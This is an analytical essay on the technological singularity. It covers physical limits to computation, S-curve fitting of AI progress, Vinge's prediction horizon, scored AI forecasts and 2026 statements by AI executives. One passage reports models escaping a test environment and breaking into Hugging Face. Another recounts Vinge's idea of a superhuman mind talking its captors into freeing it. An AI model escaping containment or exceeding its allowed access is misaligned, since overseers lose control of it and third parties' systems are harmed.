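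Nothing travels faster than light, so the space that a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of time, as Sandberg points out. After t years, a volume expanding at that limit grows by a fraction 3/t a year, which is 3 per cent after a century and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year would therefore be growing faster than the reachable space after 150 years, even if the frontier moved at the speed of light. After 10,000 years of 2 per cent growth, the economy would be 10^86 times its original size.

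The economy could get more out of each cubic metre for a while, and Sandberg thinks it less obvious that knowledge or culture has to stop growing. But knowledge has to be stored in something. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found an upper limit on the number of bits in a system of radius R and total energy E:

bits ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

Here c is the speed of light and ħ is a constant of quantum mechanics. For one kilogram within one metre, the limit is about 10^43 bits. Sandberg considers limits like this so loose that they rule out little besides infinite storage.

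Computing speed also has a limit, because a bit needs a minimum time to change state, and that time is longer when the bit has less energy. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, uses this to calculate that a one-kilogram computer can perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the computer's energy among more processors doesn't raise this limit, because each processor then runs more slowly.

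To reach that speed, the computer would have to turn its whole mass into usable energy, and its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in every 10 billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. For a computer made of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimates about 10^40 operations a second. He doesn't promise that anyone can reach either speed.

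Suppose a kilogram of today's best hardware performs 10^15 operations a second, which is about right for an AI chip. The table shows how many doublings remain and how long they would take at three constant doubling times. The longest, 2.3 years, is the historical doubling time for machine-learning hardware.

| Limit for one kilogram | Doublings left | At 2.3 years each | At a month each | At a week each |
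|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, 10^40 a second | 83 | 191 years | 6.9 years | 1.6 years |
| All mass used as energy, 5.4 × 10^50 a second | 119 | 273 years | 9.9 years | 2.3 years |

The starting figure is rough, partly because one arithmetic operation on a chip involves many of the elementary operations that Lloyd counts. But a thousandfold error changes the answer by only ten doublings, or 23 years at the historical pace.

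At that pace, the limits are about two or three centuries away. If self-improving AI somehow cut the doubling time to a week, growth would reach them within three years, but by then computers would be at least 10^25 times as fast. We can infer almost nothing about the next few decades from the fact that growth has to end there.

The universe's accelerating expansion also limits computation, because distant galaxies will eventually be out of reach. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculate how much energy anyone could ever gather in one place and divide it by the least energy needed to process a bit, which gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the entire future. They conclude that no civilization can keep Moore's law going for more than 600 years. Reaching 10^120 takes about 399 doublings, or 598 years at 18 months each. Leaving the computers spread out in space and sending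 back only their results would give about a sixth of the total.

### What an S-curve looks like from the inside

The standard equation for growth that meets a limit is the logistic one:

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/M)

M is the ceiling. While A is far below M, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A rises, the percentage growth rate, k × (1 − A/M), falls, and A levels off just below M. The amount added each year is largest at the inflexion point, where A is half of M. Sandberg applies the equation to knowledge, reasoning that if there are only so many useful facts about nature, the remaining ones get harder to find.

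The following curves all start at 1 and initially double every year.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 511,856 | 999 |

After seven years, the lowest curve is 11 per cent below the exponential. Measurements of AI such as METR's time horizons are far too rough to show such a gap. Even in year 10, when it has just passed its inflexion point, the lowest curve is still half as high as the exponential.

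The height of the ceiling is harder still to estimate. Growth has slowed by 1 per cent when A is at 1 per cent of its ceiling, and by 10 per cent when A is at 10 per cent. If an analyst could detect a 10 per cent slowdown and sees none, the ceiling is probably at least ten times the present level, but it could just as well be a million times that level.

Misjudging the ceiling can cause large errors in either direction. If the ceiling is 1,000, a forecast of continued exponential growth will be too high by a factor of 1,000 in year 20. Assuming a ceiling of 1,000 when it is really a million makes the forecast for that year too low by a factor of about 500.

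### An S-curve fitted too early

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. They put the inflexion point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, whereas METR's own attempt had put it far in the future. GPT-5 came out two months after the June date with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflexion point, so their ceiling can't have been much more than four and a half hours. Opus 4.6 then had a horizon of 12 hours, and by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person a working week.

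The fitting method probably contributed to the error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 per cent error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so a 10 per cent error on a two-hour horizon counted 14,400 times as much as one on a one-minute horizon. Their fit therefore depended almost entirely on the few newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in method makes their fit hard to compare with METR's.

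They also had a more interesting model, in which a language model's basic ability and its reasoning ability follow separate S-curves that are multiplied together. Basic ability passed its inflexion point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own in June 2026. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves can look roughly exponential until the last of them levels off, so growth lasts as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. This seems a sensible account of how technologies advance. The data could not show which forecast was right, because the model's forecast was close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattened only afterwards.

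METR's November results show no flattening, although they come from a new set of tasks. The exponential forecast was also too low. With a doubling time of seven months, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to only about ten hours by November. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed METR's data up to May, did not challenge the exponential rise. These results show that the first fit put the ceiling too low, but they don't rule out a higher one.

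Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares this forecast with other slowdowns that experts predicted too early. The United Nations repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, but they kept falling. Energy forecasters made the same mistake year after year about the growth of solar power. The airspeed record, however, did stop rising, at about 3,500 km/h, after three or four generations of engines.

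Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, the chance that it lasts another t years is 7/(7 + t), which gives a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two years. To use this rule, we must assume that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life, which is doubtful because people notice a trend more once it has become dramatic. The rule is still a better default than assuming that the slowdown starts now. A forecast based on what drives the growth, such as the cost of data centres, would be better than either.

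### Is the middle of an S-curve a singularity?

Modis, the physicist who fitted an S-curve to lists of historical milestones, thinks the idea of a singularity comes from misreading such curves. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a student essay, summarises his argument that seemingly exponential growth, such as in world population and oil production, has repeatedly turned out to follow an S-curve. People near the middle of such a curve see the fastest change ever and expect it to get faster still. According to Sandberg, Modis's best fit puts the present about halfway through the history of the universe.

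Other writers call this midpoint the singularity, and by that definition it may already have passed. Sandberg describes work by D. J. LePoire that puts the midpoint of progress in physics at 1925, and a population model by Kapitza with an inflexion point in 2000.

In the mathematical sense, nothing singular happens at the midpoint. The percentage growth rate has been falling all along and has reached half its original value. The midpoint also depends on the scale. If we plot the square of A, the inflexion point comes later by the initial doubling time of A, and if we plot the square root, it comes earlier by the same amount. If we plot the logarithm, there is no inflexion point, because the curve bends downwards from the start. People and tonnes of oil have a natural scale, so the year of greatest increase is a fact about the world, but for "technology" or "complexity" it is partly a choice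 of units.

The midpoint also need not be when growth matters most. If LePoire is right about physics, then nuclear weapons, the transistor and the laser all came after progress had begun to slow.

The S-curve as a whole is a better candidate for a turning point. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes about 6.3 times the initial doubling time, which is about 127 years if the doubling time is 20 years and six months if it is one month. Going from primitive to fully developed technology that quickly would be extraordinary because of the size and speed of the change, and the halfway date would have no special importance.

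### What an infinity in a model means

A model that predicts infinity has to be wrong at some point. The economist Robert Solow held that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible, and Sandberg quotes a 2007 paper that turns this into a test for growth models. If knowledge (A) follows the power law dA/dt = k × A^r, only exponential growth (r = 1) passes. An r above 1 gives infinite knowledge in finite time, and an r below 1 means knowledge began from nothing at a finite date in the past, which the paper also rules out.

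Sandberg replies that a simplified model of a complicated process doesn't have to hold for all time. The test also seems inconsistent, because exponential growth can't continue forever either, and nobody thinks this makes it useless for describing the last century. Similarly, Newton's law of gravity gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance, but it still predicts the orbits of the planets very well.

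A small change to the 1960 population law removes the infinity. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* multiplies the speed of growth by 1 − (N/M)^μ, which falls to zero when the population N reaches a maximum M. The corrected curve can follow the actual population with several combinations of settings, so the maximum is not fully settled even decades after population growth began to slow.

Such a correction can matter little until A nears its limit, as a comparison of dA/dt = A² with dA/dt = A² × (1 − A/10,000) shows. In both equations, A starts at 1 and the unit of time is ten years.

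| Time | Without a ceiling | With a ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year before the infinity | 10 | 9.98 |
| 5 weeks before | 100 | 96 |
| 4 days before | 1,000 | about 610 |
| The date itself | infinite | about 1,360 |
| 4 days after | no value | about 8,700 |

The model without a ceiling is accurate to within 5 per cent for almost the whole ten years, while A grows nearly a hundredfold. Ord would count such a model as a success if it also explained why growth was so fast.

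Johansen and Sornette go further, writing in a passage Sandberg quotes that singularities don't exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". This is true in the table, where A reaches its ceiling within days of the predicted date, but only because the ceiling is so high. Bellina and colleagues object that models of this type contain no limiting factor, so the date of the infinity can't be used to predict when a limit will take effect. For example, population growth began to slow more than fifty years before the date given by the 1960 formula.

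The objection seems correct. An infinity shows that the model must fail by a certain date, but the failure could come much earlier, and the model doesn't show what will follow. Growth might level off, slow down or reverse. In a model of cities that Sandberg describes, wealth creation rises faster than population, so growth heads towards infinity until resources run short and the city starts to collapse. An innovation can restart growth, but the next crisis then arrives sooner. In some versions of the model, a city four times as large at the start of a cycle has half as long to find its next innovation.

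### Ord's four phases

Besides a minimum generation time, Ord expects self-improving AI to face a limit on how capable it can become. If the capability limit were the only one, growth could keep accelerating until it neared that limit, whereas a minimum generation time alone could let growth become exponential and continue forever.

This invented example limits both how fast research can go and how much capability it can produce. Each round of research doubles capability, and a round takes a year while people do the work. As AI takes over, each round takes 10 per cent less time than the last, until rounds reach a minimum of one month. Capability can rise to at most a trillion times its level when the speed-up begins.

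| Phase | Doubling time | How long it lasts | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-speed exponential | 12 months | until AI starts to speed up research | twofold each year |
| Acceleration | falls from 10.8 months to about 1 | 8.2 years | 8-million-fold |
| Machine-speed exponential | about 1 month | a little over a year | about 12,000-fold |
| Levelling off | gets longer and longer | about 6 months from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling | tenfold at most |

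Without either limit, infinitely many rounds would finish within nine years of the start of the speed-up. The floor takes effect only about ten months before the nine-year mark, but it limits the rise in capability by that mark to about 4-billion-fold instead of infinity. The ceiling doesn't matter until later. If it were only a thousand times the starting level, growth would level off after about six years, while rounds still took four months, and there would be no machine-speed phase.

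These phases are a conjecture. Ord finds it plausible that each round multiplies capability by a roughly constant factor, but nobody has measured that factor, or the minimum generation time, for fully automated research.

### Which claims survive a limit

Physical limits mean that computing power, stored information and economic output can't become infinite or grow exponentially forever. Some other measures, such as the mean time between failures, can still become infinite without using infinite resources. Limits also count against the idea that an intelligence explosion must end in an all-knowing mind. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unfair game and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.

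Physical limits are a much weaker objection to claims about machines far more capable than people. Kurzweil's estimate for all human brains together works out at about 10^16 calculations per second per brain. Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter is 10^24 times that, or 80 doublings. Loosemore and Goertzel's claim requires machines at most a thousand times above the human level, or ten doublings. Computing power is not intelligence, so these figures don't show that such machines are possible, but the physics of computation gives no reason to think they aren't.

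Nearer limits would be more relevant. Ord lists several: the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible program, and the available data may lack information that AI needs to learn certain skills. Improvement could also stall because the AI that starts the process has flaws, or because the system becomes too complicated to improve. Any of these might stop AI slightly above the human level or far above it. Explosions that start from different systems might also end at different levels.

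A critic who relies on limits therefore has to say which limit applies and roughly where it is. "Nothing grows forever" is enough to rebut a prediction of infinite growth, but rebutting a prediction of a thousandfold gain also requires evidence that the limit is less than ten doublings away.

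## Is a limit to prediction a singularity?

Vinge's 1993 essay became famous for the claim that people today can't work out what happens once minds greater than ours exist. Sandberg's list includes this as the prediction horizon. Physical limits are no objection to the claim, because it doesn't require any quantity to grow without bound.

Vinge didn't set out the argument in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

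1. Technology will soon create minds more intelligent than people.
2. Those minds will drive further progress, so change will come much faster and will include the creation of still greater minds.
3. Our models of the future come from a world in which people did the inventing and deciding.
4. A less capable mind can't work out what a more capable one will do.
5. So our models fail once the new minds shape events.

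He supported this mostly by analogy. Animals adapt at about the speed of natural selection, while people can try out ideas in their heads thousands of times faster, and he expected the next step to be just as large. His other evidence was that science fiction writers, who had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, now felt "an opaque wall across the future" quite close by. This is weak evidence, because novelists also need a future that readers can follow.

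The argument depends most on step 4. Yudkowsky gives the usual reason for it in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, using IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an example. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at its level. This is sound, because anyone who could always predict its moves could play them and do equally well, but it applies only to predicting exact moves.

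Step 4 also depends on the kind of mind. Vinge distinguished a human-like mind that runs very fast from one that is better in kind. At a million times human speed, the fast mind would do a year of human thinking in about half a minute, but each of its thoughts might be quite familiar to us. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of running at high speed. The horizon argument is much stronger for minds that differ from ours in the way ours differ from a dog's.

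### What "unpredictable" can mean

Someone who calls the future unpredictable may mean that we can predict nothing about it, that we can't predict particular actions, or only that our forecasts will get worse.

Bostrom, in a passage quoted in Tyler's *The Singularity is Nonsense*, describes one version as a time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. That exception already allows a good deal of prediction, such as the limits on computing speed. People who say that nothing is predictable also usually go on to make predictions. Vinge's essay describes minds that copy and merge parts of themselves, communicate far faster than speech allows, and use programs of human ability as components, and it calls some of these essential features of the singularity. If we could predict nothing about the period, Vinge would have had no basis for this description,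 or for his warning that humanity might die out. Kelly, in The Technium, notes the same tension in Kurzweil and others, who expect immortality after a point beyond which supposedly nobody can see.

Vinge probably never needed such a strong claim. In a 1998 reply to critics, he said only that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He added that his scenarios were inconsistent with one another, which he considered natural for scenarios. Exploring possibilities is different from forecasting, but calling a feature essential goes beyond exploring possibilities.

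The claim about particular actions is coherent and compatible with confident forecasts of the result. Suppose a chess player can guess 40 per cent of the moves of a program rated 800 Elo points higher. The chance of guessing all 40 of its moves in a game is less than one in a million billion. But if the player forecasts that the program will win, the forecast will be right about 99 per cent of the time, leaving draws aside. The forecast becomes more reliable as the gap in ability widens, even though the moves get harder to guess.

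Vinge himself reasoned this way in expecting a superhuman mind to escape confinement, though he could not say how. He argued that if your captors thought a million times more slowly than you, you would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

Forecasting a result like this requires knowing the stronger player's goal. A chess program's goal is to win, but a superhuman mind's goals might be unknown. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, suggests a partial solution. If many such minds compete, those that seek resources will tend to gain more of them and spread, whatever goals their builders started with. He therefore expects a society of such minds to compete for computing power. The argument is weaker if a single mind is in charge, and Hutter grants that such a world could be quite different and more peaceful.

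The weakest claim, that forecasts will get worse, is coherent and very likely true of any period of rapid change, but it is vague unless the speaker specifies which forecasts and how much worse. As *Re: The Singularity*, a mailing-list post from 1998, points out, people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, nor could people in 1898 predict 1998. The post takes Vinge's real worry to be that we won't be able to imagine the possibilities at all, which is a different failure from giving a known possibility the wrong probability. One could check for this failure of imagination in hindsight by counting how many of a period's major developments nobody had described beforehand.

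### Does the horizon move?

Michael Lorrey's objection to Vinge, in a 1998 message quoted by den Otter (1998), was that the singularity would always lie ahead of us, as the horizon stays ahead of a ship. Lorrey took the singularity to be the limit of a person's view of the future, and he argued that we should be able to see further as technology amplifies our intelligence. Kelly similarly calls the singularity a "traveling mirage".

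Whether we ever reach the horizon depends on how quickly our foresight shrinks. Suppose that in 2026 people can foresee events 20 years ahead. The table shows how far ahead they can see in later years, with the date of the horizon in brackets.

| Year | Foresight stays the same | Shrinks by six months a year | Shrinks by a year every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 years (2046) | 20 years (2046) | 20 years (2046) |
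| 2036 | 20 years (2056) | 15 years (2051) | 10 years (2046) |
| 2046 | 20 years (2066) | 10 years (2056) | none (2046) |
| 2066 | 20 years (2086) | none (2066) | – |

Lorrey's objection fits the column in which foresight stays the same. Vinge's wall fits the last column, where the date stays fixed as people approach it. In the column between them, the horizon keeps receding, but people still reach it in 2066. So people may still reach a horizon that has receded in the past.

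Den Otter answered, in a passage Legg (1998) quotes in full, by tying the singularity to the arrival of superintelligence, a real event at a fixed time, "for example 30 years from now". The horizon's date then depends on when superintelligence arrives rather than on the observer, but a defender still has to show that foresight fails at that point.

### The black-hole comparison

In *Against The Singularity*, Tyler argues that a limit to prediction is more like a black hole's event horizon than its centre, so "singularity" is the wrong word for it.

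The comparison with an event horizon works in one respect. People outside the horizon receive no signals from beyond it, but someone falling through a large one would notice nothing special at that moment. Minds that took part in a technological singularity might likewise find no limit to prediction where we expect one.

The comparison with a black hole's event horizon fails in other respects. The limit of our foresight may retreat as we approach it, unlike the horizon. People who live through the 2040s will find out what the decade was like, whereas people who remain outside a black hole never learn what happened inside. An event horizon also blocks observation, not prediction. Physicists can't see a traveller who has crossed it, but their theory still predicts that the traveller will reach the centre in a finite time. Similarly, we can forecast next year even though we can't observe it.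 If Vinge is right that our models must fail, the centre of the black hole is a better comparison, because the theory itself breaks down there.

### A fact about the forecaster?

Tyler's more basic objection is that a model breaking is a problem with the model, not an event in the future. Physicists treated the infinities in their theory of black holes as a reason to look for a better theory. Tyler also thinks our forecasts are improving as we collect more data and build better models and bigger computers, which moves the limit of prediction further into the future.

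Tyler is right that unpredictability is a relation between an event and a forecaster, not a property of the event alone. That relation can still matter a great deal. If superhuman minds made decisions that no person could anticipate, people would lose the ability to plan around those decisions, even if the minds themselves found the world predictable.

Hutter contrasts outsiders, who are biological people thinking at their usual speed, with insiders, who are software minds living in a simulated world. Suppose the insiders keep turning a fixed amount of matter into better computers. For a while, outsiders could record the insiders and play the recording back slowly, but if the insiders live a thousand times as fast, one day's recording would take almost three years to watch. Eventually the recording equipment would fail to keep up, and outsiders could measure only broad statistical properties.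 The insiders would also have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from random noise. Outsiders might therefore see nothing they would recognize as intelligence.

The insiders might not notice an explosion either. If a faster computer speeds up their minds and surroundings equally, their lives feel the same, except that the world outside seems to slow down. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might go unobserved by anyone, though he admits that these scenarios are caricatures. The one for insiders depends on everything speeding up together. Minds that needed results from laboratories outside would notice the longer wait.

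If the insiders instead expand by turning more matter into computers, outsiders have to compete with them for resources and will probably lose. Outsiders could foresee this important result even if they don't understand what the insiders are doing.

The best defense of the horizon is to specify whose horizon it is. For people who rely on their own minds, foresight could fail quite suddenly when superhuman minds take over the main decisions, even if people with AI advisers could still see some way ahead. AI systems probably now match superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, on one benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. This helps Lorrey's case for people willing to rely on AI. It helps people who must first decide whether to trust the AI only by letting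 them check how its earlier forecasts turned out.

### How errors grow with lead time

One can measure a prediction horizon by recording how forecast error grows with the time between a forecast and the event. Tyler attributes the limits of prediction to chaos, in which small uncertainties about the present grow into large ones about the future. Things stay predictable for anywhere from seconds to billions of years, so Tyler sees no reason to expect all forecasts to fail on one date.

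The physicist James Clerk Maxwell used the word "singular" for something similar in the nineteenth century. In passages quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he describes a rock balanced at a singular point on a mountainside. An imperceptible push determines which of two valleys the rock falls into, so nobody can predict which. This limit to prediction is singular in an established scientific sense, and its location depends on the mountain, not on the observer. But we can predict that the rock will land in one of the two valleys. Maxwell's examples, which include the spark that starts a forest fire, also show that such points are common.

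In the simplest model of chaos, the error doubles in a fixed time D. If it starts at e and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches m, the forecast is useful for a time of

D × log₂(m/e)

Suppose a forecast starts with an error of 1 per cent and becomes useless when the error reaches 64 per cent, after six doublings. If the error doubles every ten years, the forecast is useful for 60 years. Starting with data 1,024 times as accurate allows ten more doublings, which extends this to 160 years. If events then speed up tenfold, so that the error doubles every year, the 60 and 160 years shrink to 6 and 16. Forecasts become useless much sooner, but better data still extends them, and no particular date marks a limit to prediction.

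For chaos alone to produce a wall at a fixed date, forecast errors must double faster and faster as the date approaches. Suppose that in 2026 the wall is 20 years away, and that the error doubles whenever the time remaining halves. A forecast that starts with a 1 per cent error then becomes useless a little under four months before the wall. With data 1,024 times as accurate, it lasts until less than three hours before. No improvement in the data extends the forecast past the date, because the error doubles infinitely many times before then. The horizon therefore needs a hyperbolic growth law after all. To avoid this, a defender has to rely on an event, such as the arrival of superintelligence.

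### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

AI progress is a good place to look for a limit to prediction, and several groups have scored forecasts of that progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

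One of Todd's own forecasts also missed badly. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025, and it reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts that 421 survey respondents made about a year ahead. Many of the respondents were junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) score their own scenario's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

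| Quantity and date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | Survey median | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | Survey median | 88% | 80.9% |
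| SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Lead time doesn't explain these errors very well. The survey's forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right after a year, while AI passed Todd's figure within about four months. Todd gives two reasons for the miss. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but Todd assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that, when scores rise on a logarithmic curve, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says the later forecasts were more accurate.

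### A horizon, or a bias?

If three forecasts are too low by 28, 30 and 32 points, adding 30 points to each leaves errors of at most 2. A consistent error like this is bias, and a forecaster can learn to correct it. If one forecast is 40 points too low and the others are 35 and 5 points too high, the average error is zero and no such correction helps. A prediction horizon would look more like the second case. Errors would remain large after forecasters had learned from their mistakes, and they would grow rapidly with lead time.

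Most of the scored errors look like bias. Todd predicted progress that was too slow in both of his formal misses, and his other three forecasts fell within the ranges he had given. Lifland and Kokotajlo predicted progress that was too fast. They found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and by July 2026 they put it at about 75 per cent. At that pace, what the scenario expects in 12 months takes 16. Todd also found that reading company leaders' six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. Such simple corrections wouldn't work if AI progress had become unpredictable.

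Mathematics is a harder case. In a survey from December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each. In October, Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a solution a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, partly from expecting a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. This was a mistake about which abilities go together, so extending the right trend line might not have fixed it. If surprises like this became normal across many fields, the case for a horizon would be much stronger. But even this result was imaginable, since Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted it in July 2025.

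Over the same 18 months, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment. Forecasts in Epoch AI's survey were also more accurate for benchmark scores than for revenue or public concern about AI. This supports Tyler's view that different things become unpredictable at different distances into the future, though 18 months is a short period and many of the questions depend on the same trend.

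None of this tests Vinge's wall directly, because people still made the main decisions throughout the period. A better test would be to ask AI systems and people working without AI similar one-year questions every year, correct for known biases, and see whether the remaining errors grow as AI takes over more of the work. If both groups kept their accuracy, the wall would be moving further into the future as time passed. If only the people's errors grew, there would be a limit to prediction for unaided humans, which is the version that defenders have the best reason to believe in.

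## Can a gradual change be a singularity?

Some people use "singularity" to mean a transformation that is enormous in total but arrives in ordinary-looking steps, with no infinite quantity and no sudden change. The best-known statement of this view is Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which begins "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

Altman admitted that life had so far changed less than one might expect. People still died of disease, and robots weren't walking the streets. He attributed this to how quickly people get used to things. They are amazed when AI writes a beautiful paragraph, then start wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. He concluded that the singularity happens "bit by bit", on a curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

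In the essay, Altman predicted systems that find new insights in 2026, and possibly robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. The first prediction has come true. By August 2026 OpenAI's Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

But these forecasts don't test the main claim, because Altman never says what would count as passing the event horizon. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies, even though a traveller might notice nothing there, but Altman names no quantity that would locate his. It is also hard to imagine a decade that would contradict his prediction that the 2030s may not be wildly different "in the most important ways", such as loving one's family, but will probably be wildly different in other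 very important ways.

Altman offered no test in July 2026 either, when announcing that the singularity had arrived, but described how it felt. ABC News reported Altman saying that OpenAI's staff were now living in a moment they used to discuss over lunch "in a very not-serious way". In the December interview, Altman compared the change to a new Renaissance rather than the Industrial Revolution (凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), in Chinese). The Renaissance lasted for centuries and has no agreed beginning, so the comparison makes the claimed singularity even harder to date.

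Other leaders of AI companies have made similar statements, with different meanings.

| Speaker | Statement | What it seems to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | "past the event horizon" | AI has begun to help improve AI, and there is no going back |
| Elon Musk, July 2026 | "We are in the Singularity" | AI is already superhuman at many things |
| Altman, July 2026 | "in the singularity" | A long-awaited moment has come |
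| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | "in the foothills of the singularity" | The early part of a much larger change |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 2026 | "the AI exponential" (Amodei's preferred term) | Fast, steady growth |
| Altman, December 2026 | "on the eve of the singularity" | The main change is still to come |

Musk's reason is the weakest. Being superhuman at many things can't be enough for a singularity unless someone says which things, since calculators were superhuman at arithmetic decades ago. Amodei's term implies the least, because exponential growth has no point that stands out from the rest.

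### How researchers answered

In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) took Altman's phrase to mean that AI had begun to improve itself, and thought new research supported that claim. This is an easy test to pass. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft accepts that AI is slowly coming to do most of the work of improving AI, but points out that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and in computing since the first compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions.

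*Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) sets a stricter test, requiring that a machine repeatedly improve itself and that its intelligence exceed ours. Riemer and Peter argue that today's models fail the first condition because their internal settings don't change after training. A few days before Altman's July remark, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter note that the models learned nothing from doing this.

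That argument doesn't work against an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, in which each machine designs a successor and never has to change itself. Their better argument is that AI contributes to its own development only within a process that people start. Axios similarly reported that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing centres. This is a good reason to deny that the loop is complete, but not to expect slow progress, because a process that people start can still go very fast.

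On the second condition, Riemer and Peter say that asking whether people or machines are more intelligent "does not compute", because there is no single scale for comparing them. If they are right, no machine could meet their condition, however capable. Their definition would then rule out a singularity in any year, so evidence from 2026 would be irrelevant.

Other critics proposed different tests:

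- Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group requires that people lose control of an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports Jackson's view that the Hugging Face incident failed this test, because the models were pursuing a task people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down.
- Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, requires AI that can do anything an expert can, and much more. Marcus and Miles Brundage have listed ten tasks for the lower standard of AGI, such as writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy discovery.
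- Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, requires AI that is "good at everything" and changes everything.

These tests can give opposite results. An obedient machine that surpassed every human expert would pass Marcus's test and fail Jackson's. A much less capable program that copied itself between computers and pursued goals nobody gave it could do the reverse. Seth's test is so demanding that the Industrial Revolution might fail it. The critics have good reason to reject Altman's July statement, but they haven't agreed on what would make it true.

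Seth, like Altman, observed that an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it. Altman used this to explain why the singularity feels ordinary. Seth concluded that feeling you are at a critical point is no evidence that you are at one, since you would feel the same at every other point. Seth is right, and his conclusion counts against Altman's July remark "This is the moment".

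### What makes the whole thing singular?

If every step is ordinary to the people living through it, defenders of a gradual singularity have to explain what makes the whole change singular. Its total size is a weak answer, because steady economic growth also adds up to a large change. Output per person in the United States has grown at a long-run rate of 1.7 per cent a year, which amounts to a rise of about 32-fold since 1820. No single year brought much of that increase, yet the life of a farmer in 1820 had little in common with that of an office worker today.

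Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, accepted this consequence in 2010, arguing that the singularity has already happened and that we call it the Industrial Revolution. In Shalizi's account, technology grew quickly and unpredictably, people's way of life changed completely, and vast inhuman systems for processing information (markets and bureaucracies) took control of much of it.

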